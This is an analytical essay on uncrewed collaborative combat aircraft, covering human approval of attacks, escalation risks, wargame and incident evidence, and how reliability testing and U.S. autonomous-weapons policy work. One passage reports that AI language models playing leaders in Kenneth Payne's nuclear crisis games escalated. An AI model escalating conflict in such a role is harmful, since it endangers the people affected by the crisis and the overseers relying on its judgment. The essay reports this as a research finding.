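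CNA instead concludes from such cases that the argument about who pulls the trigger is too narrow. People also control a weapon when they decide where to send it, which areas to keep it out of, and who gets which information. In the Patriot shootdown of an American F/A-18, for example, planners had not set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. Drones in Afghanistan had ten times the rate of civilian casualty incidents that crewed aircraft had. CNA blames this on a complicated chain of command and on information that didn't reach the people who needed it, and it thinks the drones' reputation for precision made the forces using them careless about procedure. It cautions that the finding applies to that time and place.

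This seems right for a CCA. An operator with a few seconds to judge a track will do much better if somebody has already closed the airspace to airliners and made sure that friendly positions appear on the display. But an airliner may leave its route to avoid a storm after the planning is finished, and only a check shortly before the shot can take account of that. CNA also says that human judgment remains essential, but objects to treating the final decision as the only place for it. Human approval also keeps the benefit that Scharre values most, the chance to stop a shared fault after the first few errors.

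### Pressure to loosen the rule

The promise that a person will order every attack is a policy, which governments can change. British defence officials are considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose the targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. One of the officials said, "Our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." Other NATO countries are having the same debate.

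The official's argument is about losing to a less scrupulous enemy, and for a CCA it depends on how much the delay for approval matters in a fight. Two jets flying towards each other, each at 280 metres per second, close 2.8 kilometres during a five-second decision. That is a modest loss if they start 40 kilometres apart but a serious one at five kilometres. CCAs carry long-range missiles, so the case for skipping approval to save time is weaker for them than for a ship defending itself against an incoming missile. Jamming is a better argument for skipping approval, since it can cut off the operator altogether. Semafor reports that drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents people from controlling them.

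According to NDTV, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine predicts a similar shift, from a person who initiates each action to one who monitors AI. A person is watching in both cases, but the shift reverses what happens when that person does nothing. Suppose the software wrongly labels ten tracks as hostile, and an overworked operator reviews only seven in time, correctly rejecting all seven. An aircraft that needs approval attacks none of the ten. One that attacks unless the operator vetoes it attacks three. If the link fails before the operator reviews any tracks, this second aircraft attacks all ten, unless engineers have programmed it to hold fire without a link.

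The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix says that automation doesn't replace human thinking. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but doesn't provide any. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which is under revision, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and an official could probably argue that either approval or a veto meets that standard.

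## Whether uncrewed aircraft make escalation more or less likely

A mistaken attack can matter most when two countries are close to war and a single shot could start one. Strategists picture escalation as a ladder, with diplomatic protests near the bottom and nuclear war at the top. A country climbs it by using more force, fighting in more places, or both.

An uncrewed combat aircraft could cause escalation in three ways. It could do something nobody ordered, such as ramming a foreign fighter. It could do what its users want but the other side could misread it, for example by taking a patrol for the start of an attack. Or a leader could send it somewhere they would never send a pilot. Better software makes unordered acts rarer, but it does little to prevent misunderstandings between governments. It may even make leaders bolder, since they would be more tempted to send a reliable aircraft.

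### The case that autonomy raises the danger

Burgess Laird of RAND, an American research organisation, made much of this case in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), an essay about a future confrontation between the United States and Russia. Together with arguments from other critics, it comes to five premises:

1. Autonomous weapons act in seconds, while leaders need minutes or hours to learn what has happened, talk to each other and agree to stop.
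2. A government that fears losing much of its force in one sudden attack has a reason to attack first.
3. The two sides' programs have never met, so nobody can predict how they will react to each other.
4. Software built to exploit every opening will treat a pause as a weakness and not as an offer to stop.
5. Losing an uncrewed aircraft costs no lives, so governments will order more provocative flights, and each flight is another chance for something to go wrong.

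Software acts quickly, but a CCA flying at 250 metres per second still needs about 27 minutes to cover 400 kilometres. That gives leaders some time before a first encounter, though very little once it has begun. The pressure to strike first comes mainly from swarms of hundreds or thousands of cheap machines, which is what Laird had in mind. A few dozen jets with a few missiles each are much less likely to make Russia fear for its whole force.

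Critics call a war that starts when two programs interact unpredictably a "flash war", after the stock market's flash crash. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists it among the feared effects of military AI. Because a person must order each shot, a CCA is less likely to start such a war, but it can still turn, chase and point its radar at another aircraft without a person's approval. In 2001, a Chinese fighter pilot died in a collision with an American surveillance aircraft, although neither side had fired.

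Laird's point about restraint is harder to answer. If one side pulls its aircraft back to make room for talks, the other side's software may register only a weaker enemy and press the attack. Engineers could program it not to chase aircraft that withdraw, but the enemy could then withdraw, regroup and come back. A pilot in the air couldn't tell whether the enemy was withdrawing for talks or to regroup either, and Laird admits that people already find such signals hard to read. Headquarters might know that talks had begun, so the risk depends heavily on whether it can still contact the aircraft.

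Laird worries most about a misunderstanding that could happen even if the software works correctly. He imagines a war around 2030 in which Russia has invaded the Baltic states and NATO sends autonomous swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad. NATO only wants to push the invaders out, but some of Russia's radars and command networks also serve its nuclear forces. Moscow might therefore conclude that NATO is trying to disarm it, and use nuclear weapons while it still can. This is a serious danger, but crewed bombers and cruise missiles would create it too. Laird says that Moscow already sees American precision weapons as a means of disarming it. CCAs will at first mostly fight other aircraft, so in such an attack they would protect the aircraft carrying it out.

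The premise that uncrewed aircraft make incursions easier to launch has the most support. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) that replacing soldiers with machines makes starting a war politically easier. They expect more small clashes between strong countries, which could grow into large ones. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a 2023 dissertation that RAND published in July 2026, reaches a more cautious result with a game-theoretic model of two major powers in a dispute over a third country. In this model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving the chance of winning, making the war cheaper, or raising the political benefit of fighting, but none of these effects is certain. The weapons can also deter an attack if they make a promise to defend the third country more believable.

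The dissertation also found that robots had no significant effect on Russian public support for a military intervention in a hypothetical scenario. Moral arguments had the most influence. But other research has found Americans more willing to support sending drones than crewed aircraft, so the effect may depend on the country or on how researchers ask the question.

### Speed and the size of each reaction

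Critics who warn about speed often combine two different quantities, how quickly each side reacts and how strongly. Suppose each hostile act provokes, on average, *r* further hostile acts by the other side. After *n* rounds of reaction, the expected number of hostile acts, counting the first, is

*1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ*

If *r* is below 1, the exchange dies out by itself. If it is above 1, the exchange grows until somebody stops it.

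Suppose, for illustration, that leaders need 30 minutes to step in. If people take 20 minutes to decide on each reaction, there is time for one round before leaders step in, compared with 15 if machines react every two minutes.

| Further acts that each act provokes (*r*) | Total after one round | Total after 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | about 8 |
| 1.2 | 2.2 | about 87 |

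Speed hardly matters when reactions are mild, but if each act provokes even slightly more than one other on average, speed turns a skirmish into a battle before leaders can intervene. An air force with fast aircraft therefore has to be very careful about the rules that determine this average, *r*, such as whether a CCA under attack may ask to return fire or must withdraw. It controls only its own side's rules, so *r* also depends on those the enemy sets.

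### Why losing a drone may calm a crisis

Defenders of uncrewed aircraft start from the same fact as the critics, that nobody aboard can die, but conclude that escalation is less likely. They argue that a government that loses a machine is under less pressure to retaliate than one that loses a pilot, which lowers *r* in the arithmetic above.

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested how escalation differs when the aircraft shot down is a drone rather than a crewed one. He randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each playing American military planners helping a fictional ally in a dispute with its neighbour. The neighbour shoots down an unarmed American surveillance aircraft over the ally's territory, and the planners have 30 minutes to recommend a response. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three learned that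 it was an MC-12, a crewed aircraft, and that all four people aboard had died. The scenario was otherwise identical.

| | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military operation to recover remains or wreckage | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Discussed the risk that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |

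An Army officer on one of the drone teams said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." One of the three teams that recommended strikes meant to hit only the Katunian forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies.

Seven games give only a rough idea of how large the effect is, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three particular teams were always going to recommend strikes, there would be only a 1 in 35 chance that exactly those three played the crewed version.

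The games compared a loss that killed four people with one that killed nobody, so they couldn't show whether the deaths or the presence of a crew made the difference. Lin-Greenberg then gave 158 American officers a similar story and had them choose among five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike. In some versions the pilot died, and in others rescuers saved him or the enemy captured him. On average, the officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot lived.

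It is uncertain how far this applies to a CCA. The players had lost an old drone that cost about $4 million, and one joked that Katunia was helping the Air Force to retire it. A CCA may cost $30 million and carries missiles. But the price may not matter much, because the United States didn't go to war in 2019 over a drone worth $130 million. Lin-Greenberg expects a country to lose patience if it keeps losing drones, especially if it has few of them. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) adds that Chinese or Russian officers might respond differently from Americans.

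The drone teams also responded to the attack. One threatened to use force next time and planned to send fighters along with later drones. This would have put pilots back within reach of the same missiles, so a second incident could have been much worse.

A mild response can also invite attacks. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they expected no retaliation. In a talk, *Game of Drones*, he summed up his theory as more frequent but less intense disputes. If drones made disputes five times as common, the total risk of war would fall only if each one were less than a fifth as likely to lead to war.

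Lin-Greenberg's *The Remote Revolution* (2025), which adds historical cases and more surveys, gives two further reasons why drones may make escalation less likely. Drones gather information that can help countries avoid a serious conflict, and a drone attack offends the target's honour less. The second reason seems doubtful if the attack kills people. According to the publisher's description, the findings "prove conclusively" that drones are far less destabilising than people commonly argue. But Lin-Greenberg calls his predictions probabilistic and warns of "moral hazard", meaning that leaders who think they have little to lose by using a drone may use force more often, according to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*.

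### Holding fire

Defenders also argue that a machine doesn't panic and that its users can order it to hold fire even if that means losing it. No commander can easily give a crew that order. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, after the crew had failed to defend the ship in time. The captain of the Vincennes knew about this the following year when he had to decide whether to fire on Iran Air 655, and his own crew might die if he waited and the aircraft proved hostile.

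A CCA flying alone could be under orders never to shoot first. If the enemy then fired a missile at it, commanders would probably lose the aircraft, but they would know what the enemy intended. Being able to wait for the enemy to fire first is probably the greatest advantage an uncrewed aircraft has over a crewed one in a crisis. It doesn't depend on advanced software, but it exists only if commanders give the order.

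The lack of panic is a smaller advantage than it seems. Software applies the firing threshold its engineers chose, whether or not there is a crisis, and if they set it too low, the software will shoot at the wrong aircraft. A frightened crew knows there is a crisis and may become more careful because of it, although the Vincennes shows that fear can have the opposite effect.

### Games with autonomous weapons in them

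*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published by RAND in 2020, describes the best-known wargame on autonomous weapons. Laird was one of its nine authors, so his essay of the same year isn't independent support for it. The game was set in a future where China dominates its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to counterbalance it, and all sides have autonomous weapons.

Yuna Wong, the lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. That may have been possible at first, but then the fighting killed people. "It was a different game after that," she said. The machines escalated in ways the players didn't expect and couldn't manage. Her account fits Lin-Greenberg's results quite well, since deaths changed the players' behaviour in both.

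The RAND report concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there was only one exploratory game and no matched version without autonomous weapons to compare it with. No actual weapons were used, so the people who designed and ran the game presumably determined what the "machines" did. The game shows one way escalation could happen, but not how likely it is.

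To signal resolve, some players changed how much autonomy their weapons had. A rival can't see a setting in a computer the way it can photograph an approaching aircraft carrier, so it might learn of the change only when the weapons behave differently. Even if the rival noticed the change, it might mistake it for preparation to attack.

Crewed aircraft may be better at showing resolve. Military Times reports that some of Lin-Greenberg's players chose a crewed B-2 bomber over an uncrewed one with similar abilities because it showed "skin in the game", though many teams asked for both. RAND suggests that crewed systems may deter better, but it found that replacing them with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment to an ally. If CCAs do deter less, a rival may push further than it would against crewed aircraft. The fact that losing a CCA matters less could then help cause a crisis,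 even though it helps calm the crisis later.

The Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution ran a later game about a crisis in the South China Sea, described in Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. The United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines, and both it and China deployed many uncrewed aircraft, ships and small submarines. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander who organised the game, found that existing rules for avoiding collisions are poorly suited to uncrewed craft. Some require lookouts, which uncrewed vessels can't have, and others explicitly cover only craft with people aboard. The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their own uncrewed craft even if China refused or cheated. Shugart thinks they would give up little by doing so, because the United States would probably program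 its craft to follow such rules anyway.

CSIS ran more controlled crisis games in 2023, randomly varying what players knew about their rival's AI. Players who didn't know how capable the rival's algorithms were escalated more, but only after the fighting had started. Human judgement remained central throughout. This is some evidence against the idea that AI by itself makes a peacetime crisis escalate. It fits Erica Lonergan's view in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) that there is "a great deal of hype" around claims that military AI will transform deterrence.

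Researchers have lately also used AI models as the players. The models in Kenneth Payne's nuclear crisis games escalated, which attracted a lot of attention. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* replies that the objectives in the game may have caused the escalation and that Payne ran very few games. The way a language model behaves when it plays a president is also poor evidence of how software that flies an aircraft would behave.

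### From remotely piloted drones to autonomous ones

Nearly all the evidence that drones calm a crisis comes from aircraft that people fly from the ground. Some of it should also apply to aircraft flown by software, such as collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs). If Iran shoots down a CCA, no American dies, just as when it shoots down a remotely piloted drone.

Pressure to retaliate depends on what the victim has lost. If an American CCA kills a Chinese pilot, Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that Chinese officers would want a stronger response than if it had destroyed a drone. The absence of an American pilot would not reduce that pressure, and it might make the death seem more insulting.

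Autonomy also makes it harder to tell whether a government intended what its aircraft did. If a Predator crosses a border, its operator either steered it there deliberately or made a mistake. A CCA might also cross because its software took it there while pursuing a target, or because an enemy hacked it. The government that owns the aircraft could blame the software, which could give both sides a way to back down. The other side could equally see this as a convenient excuse, especially if the government has used it before. Recordings from the CCA might prove the claim, but few air forces would want to show an enemy how their software makes decisions.

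Lin-Greenberg lists the effects of greater autonomy among the unanswered questions. Leaders may respond to that uncertainty with caution. Harvard's Belfer Center expects the United States to limit its use of fully autonomous weapons during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan because of the risk of escalation and because nobody can see clearly how advanced AI models reach their decisions.

### Crises with and without a crew

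Real incidents give mixed support to the idea that a lost crew leads to escalation and a lost drone doesn't.

| Date | What happened | Deaths | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1969 | North Korea shot down an American EC-121 surveillance aircraft | 31 | The United States mobilised a large force but did not attack |
| April 2001 | A Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 collided | 1 | Diplomacy |
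| October 2015 | Turkey shot down a Russian drone | 0 | No visible retaliation |
| November 2015 | Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet | 2, including a marine in the rescue | Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria |
| June 2019 | Iran shot down an American RQ-4 | 0 | The United States called off an airstrike and launched a cyberattack |
| March 2023 | A Russian fighter forced down an American MQ-9 over the Black Sea | 0 | Protests |

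The two incidents of 2015 make the fairest comparison because they involved the same countries about a month apart, and they support Lin-Greenberg. But the jet was worth far more than the drone, and Russia could deny that the drone was its own. Russia also retaliated in Syria rather than attacking Turkey itself.

The cases of 2001 and 2019 don't fit the simple view that uncrewed aircraft make escalation less likely. On 1 April 2001 the Chinese pilot Wang Wei flew too close to an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft off the island of Hainan, collided with it and died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. The United States said in a letter that it was "very sorry" for Wang's death and for landing without permission, and China released the crew without either side having used force.

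On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US RQ-4 surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. The two governments disagreed about whose airspace it was in. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries, then called them off shortly before they were due. He said the strikes might have killed about 150 people, which would have been out of proportion to the loss of a drone. If there had been people aboard, he said, "it would have made a big, big difference". The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the incident didn't start a war because the aircraft was a drone.

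The crisis with China, in which someone died, ended with a letter, while the crisis with Iran, in which no one died, came within minutes of airstrikes. This doesn't refute Lin-Greenberg, because the incidents differed in other ways. The collision was probably an accident, while Iran fired on purpose. China has nuclear weapons and was holding 24 Americans, which gave the United States strong reasons to talk. But the comparison shows that the absence of a crew is only one of several influences on escalation, and perhaps not the largest.

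The lack of a crew may also have made Iran more likely to shoot down the RQ-4. An Iranian commander said that a crewed American aircraft with 35 people aboard had been flying near the drone and that Iran had chosen not to attack it. If this is true, shooting down the drone let Iran hurt the United States without killing anyone. NATO countries make a similar distinction with Russian aircraft. MIT News notes that they typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory, but when three Russian fighters flew into Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO aircraft only intercepted them.

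The quarrel between the United States and Iran continued in December 2019, when a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor and the United States bombed the militia it blamed. On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. Iran fired missiles at bases that housed American troops. Hours later, an Iranian air-defence crew that feared a counterattack shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard.

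Both sides of the dispute can cite these events. A human death set off the worst stage, as Lin-Greenberg's theory predicts, and a drone made it possible to kill a general without risking a pilot. People using an older weapon caused the most deaths.

### A missile that nobody meant to launch

Weapons can do things nobody ordered even without autonomous software. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, which flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It damaged some property but killed nobody. India admitted the launch two days later and at first blamed a technical malfunction. An inquiry then found that officers hadn't followed procedures, and the government dismissed three of them.

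The BrahMos cruise missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan looked, for a few minutes, like an attack by one nuclear-armed country on another. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. The missile was alone and carried no warhead, and the two countries weren't in a crisis at the time. The same accident could have ended very differently three years earlier, when they were bombing each other's territory. They had agreed to warn each other about ballistic missile tests, but the agreement didn't cover cruise missiles.

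Luckey could fairly cite this case. A mistaken border crossing would be easier to correct with a CCA than with a BrahMos, because the CCA is slower and its operator could probably call it back if the radio link worked. But a missile spends nearly all its time in a launcher, while a CCA may patrol near a border for hours every day, so there are many more chances for a mistake.

### Two Soviet decisions in September 1983

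Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of why a person should make the final decision. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was on duty at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov's job was to inform his superiors, not to fire anything. He told them it was a false alarm because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The usual explanation is that the satellites registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

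Petrov relied on his idea of what a real attack would look like, which wasn't in the satellite data. Engineers could have put the same rule into the software only if they had thought of it beforehand. This is a good argument for involving someone who knows more about the world than the sensors can measure, but it is less clear how often such a person gets it right. Petrov later said he had put the odds at about even, and people tell his story because he guessed correctly.

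Twenty-five days earlier, people in the Soviet air defences had made the opposite mistake. Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 flying from Anchorage to Seoul, strayed into Soviet airspace because its autopilot wasn't following the planned route. An American reconnaissance aircraft had been flying in the region that night, and Soviet commanders decided that this was another. Near the island of Sakhalin, the fighter pilot Gennadi Osipovich caught up with the airliner and fired warning shots. He had no tracer rounds, so its crew probably never saw the shots. When the airliner climbed to save fuel and slowed down, the Soviets thought it was trying to escape. Osipovich shot it down with two missiles, killing all 269 people aboard.

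Years later he told interviewers that he had seen two rows of windows and had known it was a civilian type of aircraft. He hadn't told his controllers because they didn't ask. He also thought a military could easily use such an aircraft for its own purposes.

Image recognition software would very likely have identified the plane as a Boeing 747, but Osipovich identified it too. Software that automatically sent the identification to the ground might have helped, because somebody there could have asked what an airliner was doing in the area. An uncrewed aircraft under strict orders to stop any intruder would still have fired. Sending one wouldn't have made it easier to wait either, because Osipovich was never in danger. His commanders were in a hurry because the airliner was about to leave Soviet airspace.

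## What testing can and cannot show

The software's error rate affects how often an operator has to catch a false "hostile" label or a government has to explain a patrol that strayed. No public figure exists for a CCA. Testing could supply one, but test flights alone won't provide enough trials to rule out rare mistakes.

### From the airframe to the whole system

The airframe is the easiest part to test. Engineers measure the stress on the wings in increasingly sharp turns, and they can predict fairly safely the stress in turns between those they tested, because metal bends gradually. Software is harder to test because it can work on both sides of a value and fail at the value itself, as the F-22's computers did at the International Date Line.

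Testers of flight software know that the aircraft should hold its height, stay within its load limits and land on the runway, but testers of mission software must first decide what counts as a failure. Failures could include losing a simulated fight and calling an airliner hostile. An update that makes the software quicker to label tracks could reduce the first kind while increasing the second, and a single performance score would hide this.

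Tests of the link with the pilot need real pilots who are busy flying. Testers have to find out how long an order takes to arrive, what the aircraft does if the link fails halfway through an order, and how often a pilot rejects a wrong label.

Parts that pass tests separately can still fail together, so testers also need to test the whole system against jamming, decoys and false tracks. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18 after registering a false track, which would have done no harm if the launcher hadn't fired as soon as it was ready.

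Of all this, the Fury's missile shot in July 2026 tried out only the order to attack and the release of the missile.

### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose the software fails in a share *p* of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

Testers usually ask how high *p* could be before a clean run becomes implausible, and by convention they draw the line at a 5 per cent chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives, for any large number of trials,

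*p ≈ 3/n*

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, because a rate of 1 per cent or higher would produce such a run at most one time in 20. By the same standard, a single successful trial, such as a first missile shot, is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Trials needed if one of them fails |
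|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | about 95,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | about 470,000 |

The bottom row is a reasonable target. In the earlier illustration, 150 CCAs each met ten harmless aircraft a day. If the software wrongly labelled 1 per cent of those aircraft hostile, operators would have to catch 15 false labels a day. At an error rate of 1 in 100,000, they would have to catch one about every 67 days.

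Software also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A program that fails on average once in 100,000 trials would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300,000 without a failure. Even a program ten times as reliable would have a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once.

Live flights can't reach these numbers. If ten aircraft each flew two mock interceptions a day, 250 days a year, they would need 60 years to complete 300,000. If each trial also used a missile costing about $1 million, the missiles alone would cost $300 billion. The YFQ-42A's new autopilot had made about 43 flights by June 2026. If all of them had gone perfectly, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about 7 per cent per flight.

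Labelling is an exception, because its errors can be measured without firing a shot or even running a test. The 150 CCAs would meet 300,000 harmless aircraft in 200 days of ordinary patrols, and their recordings would show every false "hostile" label. The Air Force could start before it has the fleet by running the same software on crewed fighters, where it would label tracks without controlling anything. This would give a good estimate of the peacetime error rate, though the rate in a war could be quite different.

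### What simulation adds

If a simulated interception lasts ten minutes, a thousand computers running no faster than real time would finish 300,000 of them in about 50 hours. Simulations can also include situations that nobody would create with real aircraft, such as a full airliner flying behind the target.

Testers can reduce the number of trials further by concentrating on the dangerous cases. If an airliner strays close to a fight in one encounter out of 1,000, and the software can make a serious mistake only then, 300 clean trials of that situation would be enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 100 when an airliner is close, and so below 1 in 100,000 overall. A programme could fly some of those trials with a business jet standing in for the airliner. But the calculation depends on knowing how often the situation arises, and on being right that the software is safe in all other situations.

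To check that a simulator matches reality, engineers use it to predict a flight before the aircraft takes off. They then compare the prediction with the aircraft's actual path, the timing of its decisions and the labels it gave to tracks. If the two differ by more than an agreed margin, the engineers have to correct the simulator and repeat the earlier runs. The people who tuned the simulator should not choose the flights, since it will do well on the ones they used for tuning.

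A simulator can't reveal a fault in a situation it doesn't contain, however many encounters it runs. Suppose the software handles 300,000 simulated encounters without a mistake, but one real encounter in 1,000 is of a kind the simulator leaves out, and the software fails in a tenth of those. Its real failure rate is then at least 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit the simulation seemed to establish.

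The live flights therefore limit what the simulations can prove. If 300 realistic live encounters all match the predictions, mismatches could still occur in up to 1 per cent of encounters, and every mismatch could be a failure. So the statistics alone can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 1 in 100, however many simulations the engineers have run. The engineers may have good technical reasons to believe that the rate is far lower, but they have to argue for that because the tests don't show it. Simulation is still very useful because it finds faults that engineers can fix.

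### When the trials don't resemble the war

The 3/*n* rule applies only if each trial is an independent random sample of the conditions in which people will use the weapon. Flying the same interception 300 times in clear desert air is closer to one trial than to 300, because the software will do much the same thing each time.

A good test record can be very misleading. The M85 bomblet failed far more often in Lebanon than in its trials, and more of the same trials would not have revealed the difference.

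An enemy causes a worse problem, because the failure rate is no longer fixed. Software might mistake a certain jamming pattern for an attacker only once in a million random encounters, but an enemy that discovers the pattern can produce it every day. Testers can instead give a skilled team the aircraft's specifications and see how long the team takes to fool the aircraft. This does not produce a failure probability, but it probably tells testers more about the risk from an enemy than another thousand routine flights would.

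### After an update

Strictly speaking, an updated program is a new program with no test record. Starting again from zero after each change would be absurd, though, and it would discourage engineers from correcting known faults. How much of the old evidence still counts depends on what they changed. A proportionate scheme might look like this:

| Change | Earlier results that still count | Retest |
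|---|---|---|
| A new maintenance message | Nearly all | Automated tests of the changed part and of the lock on the weapons |
| A new tactic | Those for flight control and labelling | All the simulated missions, then a few flights |
| Retrained target recognition | Those for flight control | All the stored recordings, new recordings that the engineers haven't used, then flights against real aircraft |
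| A new radar | Those for basic flight control | Flights to collect new recordings, then the same as for retraining |

Retraining requires so much testing because it adjusts the whole recognition program. Training the program to recognise a new enemy fighter could make it misidentify an airliner that it used to identify correctly. The tests need new recordings because engineers who keep testing on the same examples will gradually fit the program to them.

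Since 8 September 2026, a Pentagon instruction has also required developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified and a person to approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These rules are sensible for ordinary code but help less with a recognition program, whose behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers that nobody can review line by line.

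A weapon that keeps learning after its release changes without a software update that engineers could test. The essay in Homeland Security News Wire notes that certification covers a system at one moment and under stated conditions, so it means less as the system continues to learn. If each of 150 aircraft learned from its own flights, the Air Force would soon have 150 slightly different programs, and an enemy could try to make them learn the wrong behavior. The essay recommends continuous monitoring and strict limits on where such weapons may operate. A CCA returns after every mission, so a simpler solution is to have it collect data in flight and let engineers do the training on the ground. They can then test the result as an ordinary update before any aircraft flies with it.

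### How well anyone measured the older weapons

A mine's design is enough to show that it cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, so trials are not needed to establish this. Armies test whether mines explode when they should. Test ranges cannot measure how many civilians a minefield will hurt, because that depends on where soldiers lay it and how long it lasts.

Air forces test missiles mainly to see whether they hit the intended target. To test whether a missile would hit the wrong target, they would need to remove the intended one after launch and leave a bystander in the missile's view, as happened by accident over the Black Sea in 2001. There seems to be no public figure for how often an AIM-120 would hit the bystander. The Army was reassured when Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, but it shot down two in 2003.

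Pilots have to pass exams and check flights. Even if these included 300 difficult identifications, which is surely more than they do, a perfect score would only rule out an error rate above 1 per cent. A critic who wants proof that a CCA errs less than once in 100,000 encounters is therefore setting a standard that no fighter pilot has ever had to meet.

It may still be reasonable to demand more testing of uncrewed aircraft. Decades of service make up for some of the tests that crewed fighters lack, although nobody has counted all the aircraft that pilots correctly chose not to attack. More importantly, an unknown error rate is more dangerous when every aircraft in the fleet runs the same program.

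Testing which of the two does better would be much easier. Testers could run crewed fighters and CCAs with an operator through the same simulated encounters and count the wrongful attacks. If pilots attacked the wrong target in 2 per cent of encounters and CCAs in 1 per cent, about 2,300 encounters each would give testers a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. A simulator centre could manage that within a year or so. Testers would learn little about a rare fault that affects the whole fleet, but they would have data to answer Luckey's question.

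### What the American rules require

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review but not from testing. A CCA that attacks only what a person selects must still undergo "rigorous" hardware and software checks and realistic trials. These tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the aircraft works against an enemy who adapts, and that it finishes an attack within the time and area its users intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off or ask the operator again. This rule is directly relevant to how long an order to attack should stay valid.

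The directive requires the Pentagon to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" and makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for reliability, but it doesn't specify what result counts as a pass. Two officials could look at the same 300 trials without a failure and disagree about whether the system had passed, and both would be complying with the directive.

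After the main operational tests, the armed services must keep collecting data and check that later changes haven't weakened critical safety features. They should use simulation and other automated tools whenever feasible. The directive treats a weapon's software as a set of states, such as searching, tracking or cleared to fire, with rules for moving between them. A new state needs its own tests, while a change in the rules, such as letting a CCA go from "link lost" to "attacking", may require a new trial of the entire system. The directive also requires proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, which is hard to reconcile with thorough retesting unless much of it is automated.

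If a weapon selects its own targets, senior officials check before development begins that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that adequate test plans exist. Before fielding, they review the test results and check that somebody will monitor the weapon in service. A substantial change in its algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review. If the military need is urgent, the deputy defense secretary can waive the review, but the testing rules still apply.

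The Pentagon has revealed little about which weapons have gone through its review of autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. This makes it hard to judge how well the review works.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews of it (the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026)). The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the systems must be "robust, steerable, controllable".

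A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions about it. Gallego (2026) objected that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy would then have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident. Even people who care only about military strength therefore have a good reason to worry about harm to foreign civilians.

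The Pentagon's public answer was weaker. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". But the directive sets out how the Pentagon can approve weapons that need no further human input. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried than Gallego. He trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, though he would like Congress to require human judgment by law.

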